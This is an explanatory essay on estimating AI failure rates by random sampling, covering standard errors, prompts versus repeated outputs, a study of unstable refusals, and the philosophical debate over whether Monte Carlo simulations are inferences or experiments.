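# What random sampling can show about the behaviour of AI systems

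## What does it mean to test an AI system by random sampling?

An AI system such as a chatbot takes an input (for a language model, a piece of text called a prompt) and produces an output. There are far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers who want to know how often the system misbehaves usually draw some inputs at random, run the system on them and count the failures. The share of failures in the sample estimates the share among all the inputs that the testers might have drawn.

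Testing an AI system by random sampling is an application of the Monte Carlo method, which approximates an average over many cases by averaging over randomly drawn ones. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam thought of the method in 1946, while playing solitaire during an illness. He wanted to know the chance of winning a game, could not calculate it, and realized he could instead play a hundred games and count the wins. Physicists at Los Alamos soon used the idea to study neutrons in nuclear weapons. Philosophers still dispute whether people can learn anything from such a procedure that its assumptions do not already contain.

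The *test distribution*, Q, is the set of probabilities with which the tester draws inputs. The *deployment distribution*, P, is the set of probabilities with which inputs occur in real use. Q and P can differ, and whether results carry over from one to the other is a separate problem. The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The *failure rate* is the probability that the grader scores the output on a randomly drawn input as a failure, so it depends on both the distribution and the grader. Testers use random sampling to find out how common failures are. In *red-teaming*, they instead deliberately try to make a system fail, and a single working attack shows that a failure exists.

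### Three places where chance enters

The first source of randomness is the choice of inputs. Another draw from Q would have produced different prompts, some of them more likely to make the system fail.

Randomness also enters through the model's own outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* is a setting that adjusts the probabilities before the pick. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values shift weight towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so reusing a seed should reproduce the same picks, and changing it should give new ones.

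Scores vary between runs even at temperature 0, which ought to remove this chance altogether. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models, each in two software frameworks and at two temperatures. Every combination was run ten times on the 500 programming tasks of a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one model solved 18.2% of the tasks in its worst run and 21.4% in its best. The paper attributes this variation to rounding, parallel computation and the batching of requests on the servers, and to the environment.

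Lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers also changes the behaviour under test. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advised against it unless the tester wants to study the model at the new temperature. A prompt that produces a harmful answer three times in ten at temperature 1 may never produce one at temperature 0.

The remaining source of variation is the test environment. It matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits and unstable outside services among the things that can change results between trials. Testers can prevent much of this variation by restoring the environment to the same state before every run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, does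 this, yet one model's scores on the same task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. Because the starting state was fixed, most of that spread must come from the agent's own choices, where a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

### The failure rate as an average

Let x be an input and y an output. Write M(y | x) for the probability that the system produces y when given x; for an agent, y stands for the whole run, and M includes whatever chance the environment adds. Let g(x, y) equal 1 if the grader scores the output as a failure and 0 otherwise. Each input then has its own probability of producing a failure, its *elicitation probability*:

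p(x) = Σ M(y | x) · g(x, y), summed over all outputs y

The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the inputs, weighted by Q:

F = Σ Q(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

Nobody can compute either sum directly for a language model. The tester instead draws n inputs independently from Q, collects one output for each, and takes the plain average of the grades. That average is the Monte Carlo estimate:

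F̂ = (1/n) · Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n draws

Its *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically lands from F merely because the tester drew these n cases and no others. For grades of 0 and 1, Miller gives the formula as

SE = √( F̂ · (1 − F̂) / n )

Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, because n is under a square root. The method's great attraction is that the formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so a thousand draws give the same precision whether the tester draws from a million prompts or a trillion.

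### Four failures in 1,000 prompts

Suppose a company keeps a log of the prompts its users have sent to a chatbot. A tester draws 1,000 of them, independently and with equal probability for every entry, and runs the current model once on each. A grader scores 4 outputs as failures. The estimated failure rate is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and the standard error is √(0.004 × 0.996 / 1,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from just above 0% to about 0.8%. This approximation is crude with only four failures, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives roughly 0.1% to 1.0%.

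The tester measured only how many outputs this grader marked on these 1,000 prompts, which was four. The rest of the statement "0.4%, give or take 0.2 points" depends on choices people made and on arithmetic. The tester chose to define Q as the log with equal weight on each entry, so a request that users sent a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one they sent once. The company had already decided which conversations to keep in the log, and people also chose the grader's rule and the temperature. The tester calculated the standard error from the count, assuming that the draws were independent. It covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes, even if the grader misses half of all failures.

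Drawing the prompts at random does, however, let testers infer from 1,000 prompts how the model would behave on the rest of the log, where nobody has run it. They can do this without a theory of how the model works.

Many published evaluations use whatever questions somebody wrote or collected, and the population behind those questions is only assumed. Miller asks the reader to suppose that the questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the 100 most recent public problems from a programming site, and concede that their set is "a census of one window rather than a random draw". *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is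 performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only estimates of generalized accuracy have to include the uncertainty from selecting the questions.

### Why more outputs do not replace more prompts

A tester with money left over might run each of the 1,000 prompts ten times instead of looking for new ones. Whether this helps depends on where the variation lies. If the tester collects K outputs for each of n prompts, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

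Var(F̂) = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of p(x) from prompt to prompt, and W is the average variance between repeated outputs to the same prompt. Raising K shrinks only W/K. Raising n shrinks everything.

The four failures in the example could occur because 0.4% of the prompts in the log fail every time and the others never do, or because every prompt fails on 0.4% of its runs. With one output per prompt, the failure rate and the standard error are the same in both cases, so the count fits both equally well.

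| Design | Standard error if 0.4% of prompts always fail | Standard error if every prompt fails 0.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 output each | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 outputs each | 0.20 points | 0.06 points |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 output each | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |

Ten thousand outputs from 1,000 prompts provide as much information as somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 independent observations. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, a tester who treats all the outputs as independent will report a standard error about three times too small.

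Measurements on real models are mostly closer to the case of prompts with settled outcomes. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompt templates, at a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Zhou and colleagues note that repetition would help more at a higher temperature or with more problems that models pass only some of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues found a case where repetition helps more. When GPT-4o with web search attempted the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about 70% of the variance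 was between trials of the same question.

For a fixed number of runs, the formula still gives a lower standard error with new prompts than with repeated ones. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between prompts is five times the variance within them, and 400 runs split over 100 prompts give a standard error 68% lower than the same number split over 10. (The paper also gives a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, which is the pooling mistake.) The preference for new prompts assumes that they cost nothing. Where somebody has to write and verify each one, repetition can be worthwhile, and on the data of Zhou and colleagues it becomes so once a new prompt costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

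New prompts also have to differ in substance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines arithmetic problems that share templates. The score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from only ten. A tester who picked 20 users from the company's log and took 50 prompts from each would have a similar problem. If each user keeps asking for much the same thing, the 1,000 prompts give little more information than 20 independent draws would.

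Sampling several outputs per question is especially useful for a common task, finding out which of two models fails more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the differences in difficulty largely cancelled, because similar models tend to fail the same questions. The remaining noise came mostly from variation in the outputs, which averaging over repeated outputs reduces. Estimating how often a single model fails is a different problem, because there is no second model to cancel the differences in difficulty.

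### A study of unstable refusals

Safety tests often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) examined how reliable a single output is. The study ran 876 harmful prompts through four fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature. This gave 20 outputs per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. Other language models labelled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels on different runs.

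For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then treated the majority label among a prompt's 20 outputs as correct. One randomly chosen output matched that label for 92.4% of prompts, and using three outputs per prompt raised agreement to 95%. However, the 20 outputs were generated at four temperatures, and a test would normally use one. In a revised version, Larsen also compared outputs at a single temperature. One output agreed with the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

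The 7.6% applies to the labels of individual prompts, not to the overall failure rate. Some prompts look safer on a single run than they are and others look worse, but these errors tend to cancel in the average, so one output per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of F. The majority label is also an odd standard of truth for safety. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, and its majority label is "partial". Someone who can ask again cares about p(x) for that prompt. Among the 454 pairs of prompt and model with at least one full compliance, Larsen reported that the median number of attempts needed to get one was two.

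Some of the instability also came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 to 154 of the prompts, but the grader's labels for 9 of those prompts were mixed. The revision also changed the stated source of the 876 prompts, from BeaverTails, a public dataset, in the December 2025 version to two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. It warns that BeaverTails prompts may behave differently. The tallies barely changed, but anyone who had cited them as evidence about BeaverTails would have to withdraw the claim.

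## Does a Monte Carlo simulation tell us anything that is not in its assumptions?

In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, the philosophers Beisbart and Norton (2012) claim that a Monte Carlo simulation is an argument in the logician's sense, a set of premises and the conclusion that follows from them. They think its resemblance to an experiment is superficial, even though somebody sets it up, chance takes over, and nobody knows the result until the run has finished.

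This claim is one application of the *argument view*, the thesis that a computer simulation gives knowledge of the world only by inferring conclusions from the assumptions built into it. Monte Carlo simulations are a difficult case for this view because a coin toss isn't a step in anyone's reasoning. Beisbart and Norton accept that these simulations surprise people and produce results that nobody could get in practice by other means. They deny only that running the simulation adds information about the world beyond what the assumptions already contain.

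### Discovery and inference

Beisbart and Norton recognize two ways of gaining knowledge. One, *discovery*, is learning about a system by observing it or, in an experiment, by interfering with it and observing what happens. Robert Millikan suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to find the charge of the electron, and Henry Cavendish used a torsion balance to measure the gravitational pull between lead masses. Both also had to reason about their results. Millikan had to generalize from the few electrons in his apparatus to all electrons. Beisbart and Norton treat such reasoning as secondary, since Millikan would have had nothing to generalize if the oil drops hadn't moved as they did.

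*Inference* derives further conclusions from what people already know, without observing the world again. It is reliable if it preserves truth, as a valid deduction does, or makes the conclusion highly probable, as a strong inductive argument does.

An ordinary simulation without any randomness shows what they have in mind. The angle θ of a swinging pendulum of length L obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) · sin θ

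where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings a physicist can replace sin θ with θ and solve the equation on paper. Alternatively, a computer can assume that the acceleration stays constant for a very short time, calculate the new angle and speed, and repeat this thousands of times. The physicist and the computer both start from the same equation, and both introduce an error that somebody has to estimate. With the simplest step-by-step method, the error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the step, so the programmer can halve the step and see how far the answer moves. The computer takes many crude steps where the physicist takes a few clever ones, but Beisbart and Norton see no other difference that matters to the source of the knowledge.

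### The argument by elimination

Beisbart and Norton defend their thesis with an indirect argument and a direct one. The indirect argument is that a Monte Carlo simulation gives knowledge either by discovery or by inference, and since it doesn't work by discovery, it works by inference.

The premise that a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't work by discovery needs some defence, because the simulation can take its random numbers from a physical process, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, radioactive decay measured by a Geiger counter, or thermal noise in a circuit. Someone who spins a wheel and writes down where the ball lands is certainly observing the world.

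Beisbart and Norton reply that nobody learns anything about the wheel from the simulation. The user has to know in advance how the numbers are distributed, for example that every number is equally likely. If the spins revealed an unknown quirk of the wheel, that would be a defect in the simulation. The user can also replace the wheel with the Geiger counter and get about the same answer, or take the numbers from a *pseudo-random generator*, a fixed formula whose outputs pass statistical tests for randomness, as most simulations already do. Since the simulation works equally well without the wheel, the knowledge can't come from contact with the wheel.

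Exchanging one randomizer for another gives strong evidence that the simulation isn't an investigation of the randomizer. But if some other part of the set-up had unknown properties, the exchange would not show that the simulation discovers nothing.

### Estimating π/4 with random numbers

The direct argument consists in looking at what a Monte Carlo simulation does, step by step. Beisbart and Norton use the function √(1 − x²), whose graph between 0 and 1 is a quarter of a circle of radius 1. The average height of that curve equals the area under it, which is π/4, or about 0.785398. To estimate it, they take N random numbers rᵢ between 0 and 1, work out the height of the curve at each, and average the heights:

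π/4 ≈ (1/N) · Σ √(1 − rᵢ²), summed over the N numbers

Their random numbers come from a formula. Each whole number Xᵢ gives the next one by the rule

Xᵢ₊₁ = (1664525 · Xᵢ + 1013904223) mod 2³²

where "mod 2³²" means keeping only the remainder after division by 2³². Dividing each X by 2³² gives a number between 0 and 1. Starting from X₀ = 0, the first number is about 0.236, and the curve's height there is about 0.972. They ran the calculation from two starting values.

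| Starting value | 100 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816315 | 0.795922 | 0.785052 |
| 1 | 0.773266 | 0.774889 | 0.787492 |

With 100 points, one estimate is 0.031 too high and the other is 0.012 too low. With 10,000 points, the errors shrink to about 0.0003 and 0.002. These errors are ordinary for samples of these sizes. The heights of the curve have a standard deviation of about 0.223, so the standard error is 0.223/√N, or about 0.022 for 100 points and 0.002 for 10,000. All six estimates lie within one and a half standard errors of the true value.

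Anyone who starts from 0 and follows the rule for 10,000 steps must get 0.785052. That part is arithmetic. But arithmetic alone doesn't explain why 0.785052 should have anything to do with π/4, and for this a second argument is necessary, about the calculation as a whole. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

- **P1.** The 10,000 random numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
- **P2.** Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.785052.
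- **P3.** If a set of numbers is large and uniformly distributed, the formula very probably gives a value close to π/4.
- **C.** Very probably, π/4 is approximately 0.785052.

Statistical tests or a mathematical analysis of the generator support P1. P2 states the result of the arithmetic. P3 relies on a theorem about averages of random quantities, which holds for well-behaved functions but doesn't by itself establish how many points are enough.

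The words "very probably" in the conclusion are a little odd, because π/4 is a fixed number, and so is the estimate once somebody has chosen the starting value. The probability has to belong to the procedure, in the sense that most starting values would give an estimate close to π/4. Beisbart and Norton say only that they mean an objective kind of probability, closely tied to frequencies. Bayesian critics of Monte Carlo pursue the question further, but they object to the use of random points, not to the claim that the method is an inference.

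### Adding up the first million integers

A second example shows how little the randomness contributes. Suppose somebody wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. They could add the numbers in order, or write them on slips, put the slips in an urn, draw them at random, and add them in that order. The total is the same either way, and we would not call the second method an experiment on the urn.

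Now suppose that they draw only 10,000 slips, returning each one to the urn after reading it, and multiply the sum of the draws by 100. This is a Monte Carlo estimate. Beisbart and Norton calculate that it will probably land within 1.15% of the right answer, which is 500,000,500,000. The figure is two standard deviations of the estimate, as a fraction of the true sum, and for N draws it is approximately

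2 / √(3N)

With N = 10,000 this gives 2/173.2, or 0.0115. The user has skipped 99% of the work and made an approximate deduction instead of an exact one. They therefore need an argument about how far the result from a sample of this size is likely to be from the exact answer.

### From numbers to pollen grains

Neither example concerns the physical world, which is what most scientists who run simulations care about. Beisbart and Norton therefore turn to Brownian motion, the zigzag movement of a pollen grain in a liquid. In a simple model, the grain starts at position 0 and at each moment takes a step whose size and direction are drawn at random from a probability distribution. A sequence of 1,000 steps makes one possible path. To estimate the grain's average final position, the computer generates many paths and averages their end points.

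Each path is a chain of inferences of the form "if the grain is here now and takes this step, it will be there a moment later." As with π/4, a second argument shows that the average over many paths is probably close to the average over all possible paths. The only new element is an empirical assumption about the probability distribution of the steps.

That assumption limits what the simulation can show. If the liquid has a slight current, but the programmer doesn't know this and makes steps to the left and right equally likely, a million simulated paths will give a very precise estimate that the grain stays, on average, where it started. Simulating more paths will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error. Somebody who watches real pollen through a microscope may discover the drift within minutes, because they aren't inferring the grain's movement from the programmer's assumption.

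### How an inference can teach anybody anything

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that people can learn from a conclusion that was already in the assumptions, because they don't know everything that follows from what they know. Somebody who works through a sound argument can end up with a justified belief that they didn't have before. He adds that anyone who thinks this isn't real novelty needs to explain what real novelty would be.

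Hardly anybody knows the square root of 234,398 offhand, so working it out (it is about 484.15) gives us new knowledge. Beisbart and Norton use this example to warn about the word "experiment". If an experiment is any activity whose outcome nobody knows beforehand, then calculating a square root is an experiment, and so is a Monte Carlo simulation, but the word no longer has anything to do with observing the world.

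The argument view comes from Norton's earlier work on thought experiments. In a thought experiment, a scientist imagines a situation and works out what would happen, as Galileo did with falling bodies of different weights. To explain how people can learn about nature by imagining things, Norton proposed that a thought experiment is an argument with some picturesque details. He claimed that any thought experiment can be reconstructed as an argument that justifies the conclusion equally well, and that a person who conducts the thought experiment is in fact going through that argument.

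Beisbart makes the same two claims about computer simulations, though he has doubts about Norton's original version, which was about thought experiments. He thinks it naive to suppose that people always reason from premises to a conclusion when they picture an imaginary case, since sometimes they just seem to see what would happen. This doubt does not apply to a computer program, which reaches its results only through explicit steps. The argument view is therefore better supported for simulations than for thought experiments.

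Computers round numbers, so one that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. The printed output therefore doesn't follow strictly from the assumptions, and Beisbart has to weaken the conclusion of the reconstruction to say that the quantities take *approximately* the printed values.

Beisbart's other claim, that running a simulation amounts to going through the argument, is harder to accept, because the scientist may be thinking about something else while the program runs. He appeals to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, on which a person and a device such as a notebook or calculator can form a single thinking system. He admits that the claim may be true only if one stretches the notion of reasoning a bit. The claim hardly matters here, because whether a simulation can show more than its assumptions contain depends on how the result is justified, and the reconstruction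 settles that without a theory of what counts as part of a mind.

On this account, a simulation establishes that the result holds if the assumptions do. A weather simulation gives knowledge about tomorrow only if the initial measurements and the model of the atmosphere are good enough. Simulation scientists call the separate job of showing this validation, and Beisbart concedes that his reconstruction doesn't explain how they do it. This is a large concession in practice, because much of the difficulty in trusting a simulation lies in validation. The argument view mainly helps the user locate that difficulty.

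### The case for calling simulations experiments

Paul Humphreys argued in 1994 that Monte Carlo methods belong to a new category, *numerical experimentation*, somewhere between experiments and mathematical techniques. He accepted that they aren't experiments in the proper sense, but he thought they differ from techniques such as cutting off an infinite series after enough terms, because they generate the paths of individual particles, and the final distribution can be obtained only by running those paths on a real machine.

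Beisbart and Norton answer that the simulated particles only represent real ones. Millikan's oil drops were real and could have behaved in ways he didn't expect, whereas a simulated particle moves according to the assumed probabilities. The scientist may apply the same statistics to both, but the simulation's data came from the assumptions. Humphreys is surely right that in many cases nobody could get the distribution without simulating the paths, and Beisbart and Norton readily accept that this makes the computer indispensable in practice.

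Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, give a different argument against a middle category. They argue that the claim that simulations lie "between" theory and experiment is false if it means that they are more reliable than theoretical models and less reliable than experiments, since reliability varies from case to case. If it means only that simulations share some features with each, the claim is true, but it is equally true of thought experiments and of mathematical models solved with pencil and paper.

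Michael Dietrich went further than Humphreys. In a 1996 article on population genetics, he argued that Monte Carlo simulations have the basic structure of a controlled experiment, since the geneticist varies some quantities, holds others fixed and records the effect. He also reported that geneticists used simulations as a benchmark for theoretical work, much as they would use experiments. Beisbart and Norton reply that a simulation can share the structure or role of an experiment without being one. The geneticist varies the conditions in a model, and no actual population changes.

 

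The reply seems right in substance, though it covers the benchmark only briefly. When a theoretical approximation agrees with a simulation, geneticists learn that the approximation hasn't distorted the consequences of their assumptions. That is useful, but to learn whether real populations satisfy those assumptions, they would need data on those populations.

Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that there is no good reason to deny that many simulations are experiments, because experimenters also rely on models to interpret their instruments and often study one thing to learn about another. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives the example of Mendel, who grew pea plants but wanted to understand heredity in general.

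Beisbart doesn't dispute that simulations resemble experiments in these ways. He objects that an experiment is convincing because the experimenter observes the system they manipulated, whereas somebody who simulates a fluid neither manipulates nor observes one. The encyclopedia reports a related distinction by Isabelle Peschard between what an experiment is directly about and the wider interest behind it. An experiment on worms is about worms, even if the biologist hopes to understand genes in all animals. A simulation of a storm isn't about the computer in the same way. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be partly a dispute over words, since one could insist that the simulation is about the computer and that the storm is only the motive. However, scientists who publish storm simulations don't present their findings as being about the computer.

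Wendy Parker, also writing in 2009, pointed out that a simulation is a physical process in a computer and can go wrong in physical ways. Beisbart and Norton accept that users have to trust the hardware, but they deny that this makes the simulation an experiment on it. A hardware fault can also occur when a computer adds 4,668,570,242 and 6,980,836,254, but that doesn't make the addition an experiment. In *Computer simulations as experiments* (2008), Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert likewise deny that simulations owe their predictive power to running on physical machines, and look for the explanation in what the computer's states represent.

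Parker made another point that these replies do not refute. We learn about a system by studying something that resembles it in the relevant respects, and a simulation can resemble it more closely than an experiment does. A simulation of the solar system based on good celestial mechanics will predict the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. Frigg and Reiss similarly note that the walls of a wind tunnel create turbulence that the open atmosphere lacks, so a well-calibrated computer model may be the better guide. This is consistent with the argument view, because an inference from well-supported premises can easily be more reliable than an experiment on a poor substitute. Being an inference therefore doesn't by itself make a simulation second-rate evidence.

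Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, later argued that an experimenter must intervene on a system and observe that same system, doing both chiefly to find out how it reacts. A potter who shapes clay and watches it isn't experimenting, because the potter watches only to guide the shaping. If simulations were experiments, the system would have to be either the computer hardware or the target of the simulation, and Beisbart argues that neither fits. He proposes that a simulation can *model* a possible experiment, which would explain why simulations and experiments feel so alike to the people who run them.

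### Are there really only two ways of knowing?

The argument by elimination depends on the claim that discovery and inference are the only ways of gaining knowledge. Beisbart and Norton support this claim by dividing all methods into those that depend on contact with the world and those that don't, which covers every case. With contact, people observe or experiment, which is discovery. Without it, Beisbart and Norton say, the obvious thing to do is to transform what one already knows, which is inference. This doesn't prove that nothing else is possible, and they don't claim it does. They mention James Robert Brown's proposal that thought experiments allow a kind of Platonic perception of the laws of nature, but set it aside for simulations because every step of a simulation is open to inspection. This is reasonable, since it is hard to see where such perception could enter a series of arithmetic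 steps.

Testimony is a more serious candidate. People know many things because somebody told them, and the philosopher Tyler Burge holds that, other things being equal, they are entitled to rely on what others tell them even if they cannot justify doing so themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart himself argued in 2017 that it is reasonable to trust simulations in a similar way, as long as everything is working smoothly. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that simulations are too opaque and too dependent on contestable choices to be trusted by default.

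If Beisbart is right about trust, a scientist who reads a result off the screen gains knowledge without experimenting on the target or following the inference, so discovery and inference are not the only ways to come to know something. But testimony only passes on knowledge that someone first got another way. If a colleague reports the sum of a long column of figures, the listener knows it by testimony, but the colleague had to add the figures. Likewise, the computer's output can be worth trusting only because the calculation behind it was sound.

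Premise P2 in the π/4 example raises the same difficulty. Nobody has checked 10,000 square roots by hand. The user believes that the formula gives 0.785052 because a machine displayed that number. Reading a display is an observation, so the user's grounds are partly empirical. Beisbart and Norton point out that mathematicians are in the same position. Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres using a computer that solved about 100,000 subsidiary problems, and twelve referees worked on the proof for four years but could not confirm all of it. It would still be strange to call the theorem a discovery about computers. Reading the display gives the user a reason to believe that the calculation had a certain result, but it adds no information about spheres or pollen beyond what went into the calculation.

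Some philosophers give more weight to the differences between simulations and ordinary arguments. In *Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018), Boge grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them or learn from them in the way they do with arguments. He prefers to call them surrogate experiments, which scientists knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, philosophers spent most of 25 years likening simulations to either models or experiments, and some newer proposals reject both comparisons. Alvarado, for example, treats simulations as scientific instruments, which engineers have to refine and calibrate. This may well be a better description of how laboratories handle them, but it doesn't supply a third source of information. A telescope receives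 light from a star, while a simulation of the star gets information about it only from the measurements people put in.

The claim that there are only two modes is thus too strong as a general theory of knowledge, but the argument about Monte Carlo needs only the weaker premise that information about a target reaches the user either through contact with that target or through the assumptions. None of the rival accounts gives a counterexample to this premise, so Beisbart and Norton's conclusion holds for π/4, the million integers and the simulated pollen grain.

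Beisbart and Norton's claim that Monte Carlo simulations are not experiments holds because somebody specified every relevant part of those simulations in advance. In a note, they consider a physical randomizer that produces the right sort of numbers, but with a probability distribution nobody knows, so no software could replace it. They call this case peculiar and say they wouldn't object to describing it as a real experiment. It is less peculiar in AI testing, where testers run the actual system because nobody can write down its failure probabilities beforehand.

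## Is running an AI system on random inputs an experiment or a calculation?

Running a chatbot on 1,000 prompts from a company's log follows much the same procedure as estimating π/4 with random numbers. If the estimate of π/4 is an inference, the estimated failure rate seems to be one too. Beisbart and Norton distinguish discovery from inference but do not discuss tests of AI systems. Applying their distinction to these tests therefore extends it, and there is a case for calling the tests experiments and a case for calling them calculations.

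### The case for an experiment

The programmer of the pollen simulation wrote down the probability of every step, but the chatbot's tester writes down only Q and has to run the chatbot to learn anything about p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure.

Beisbart and Norton's check, which is to swap one randomizer for another, supports this reading. A tester who picks the prompts with a different random number generator can expect about the same failure rate, but replacing the chatbot with another company's may raise it tenfold. Beisbart and Norton hold that a method includes discovery only if it records previously unknown properties of a particular physical system. Counting failures seems to do that for the chatbot, though not for the generator.

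They also accept that someone who tests a randomizer and finds that its numbers aren't independent has learned something about the randomizer. A chatbot resembles the case they conceded, because nobody knows its probabilities either. If anything, it is the clearer case, because the tester is trying to find out those probabilities.

The test also meets Beisbart's 2018 conditions for an experiment. The tester intervenes on the system by sending it a prompt and observes the same system's output, in order to learn how it reacts. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio, in *Computing and Experiments*, illustrate the role of intervention with a drop of water. Looking at the drop through a microscope is only an observation, but adding a reagent to reveal microorganisms is an experimental procedure. Similarly, reading a chatbot's conversations from last month is an observation, but sending the same prompts to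 the current model is an experiment.

Computer scientists have called programs experiments since at least 1976, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote, in a passage that Schiaffonati and Verdicchio quote, that "Each new program that is built is an experiment." Newell and Simon thought a few runs would usually be enough, because people can inspect a program and see why it failed. That was reasonable for the programs of 1976, but a large language model contains billions of numbers, and people usually can't tell from them which prompts will cause trouble. Schiaffonati and Verdicchio also find Newell and Simon's idea of an experiment rather naive, since it doesn't mention principles of experimentation such as comparison and repeatability. A sampled test with a fixed grader and a recorded set of prompts meets those standards better than building a program and seeing what happens.

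Angius (2014), in *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing*, compares the methods software engineers use to check test results with the ways scientists tell valid experimental results from invalid ones. One of these methods is fault seeding, in which engineers plant known faults and count how many their tests catch. An AI tester could check the grader in the same way, by planting known failures. If the grader catches only 40 of 50, then the sample in which it found four failures probably contained about five. However, Angius describes software tests as attempts that are likely to falsify a hypothesis about the program. This description fits red-teaming better than it fits random prompts, most of which are harmless.

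### The case for a calculation

The weights of a language model are numbers that training has fixed, and its code is a list of instructions for combining them with the prompt. Suppose that for some prompt the arithmetic gives a score of 1.2 to the word "Sure" and 2.6 to the word "Sorry", and that no other word has a real chance. At temperature 1, the probability of "Sure" is

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^2.6) ≈ 0.198

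The software then takes a number between 0 and 1 from its generator and writes "Sure" if the number is below 0.198. If the seed yields 0.731, the answer begins with "Sorry". A person could do all this on paper. A full answer takes many such steps, and a test takes a thousand answers, but the weights, the code, the prompts, the seed and a fixed grading rule together determine the count of four failures, just as the starting value 0 determined the result 0.785052 in the π/4 example.

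The comparison between a chatbot and an unknown randomizer, such as a loaded die, is also questionable. Software can't replace an unknown randomizer, but a chatbot already is software, and anyone with the file can copy it exactly. One could reply that copying a loaded die doesn't reveal how it is loaded. A defender of the calculation view can answer that nobody has a full written description of the die, whereas the chatbot's file is a full description of the chatbot.

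Beisbart gives a more general argument, which he calls the over-control argument. He borrows Kant's comparison of an experimenter to a judge who makes witnesses answer questions. If the way of asking already settles the answer, the answer does not come from nature. He calls a result over-controlled if it follows logically from the assumptions needed to run the study. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, which looked for the earth's motion through a supposed ether, was not over-controlled. A computer simulation of it would have been, since the programmer would have had to assume, at least implicitly, whether the earth moves through the ether. A chatbot's weights and code likewise seem to settle its answers before anyone asks.

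Beisbart also argues that running a simulation isn't an experiment on the computer. Someone who reads "1.2" on a printout may learn the simulated temperature of a star, but learns nothing about the processor and may not know which machine in a network ran the simulation. In a footnote, he extends the argument to all computations. Similarly, people who test a chatbot over the internet don't know which machine answered them.

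### Why the weights are not assumptions

The best defence of the experimental reading is Beisbart's reply to a critic. The critic points out that physicists sometimes know the equations that govern a fluid but experiment on it anyway because they can't solve them. Such an experiment seems over-controlled, since its outcome follows from known equations. Beisbart answers that the physicists would run the same experiment if they didn't know the equations. Outside testers of the chatbot likewise often have no access to its weights, and they would run the same test if they did.

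The developer has to load the chatbot's weights, just as the programmer has to enter step probabilities to simulate the pollen. But the step probabilities describe the pollen, and the description can be false, for example if the liquid has a current that the programmer left out. The weights are part of the chatbot, as the rod is part of a pendulum, rather than a description of it. The developer can still load the wrong version, and would then be wrong to assume that the tested chatbot is the one customers use.

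Beisbart's argument about hardware has less force here for a similar reason. It concerns people who use a computer to learn about a star, but the tester wants to learn about the running service itself, and the outputs on the screen are the behaviour being studied. Beisbart also allows that people who run a program to check a computer's accuracy may be experimenting.

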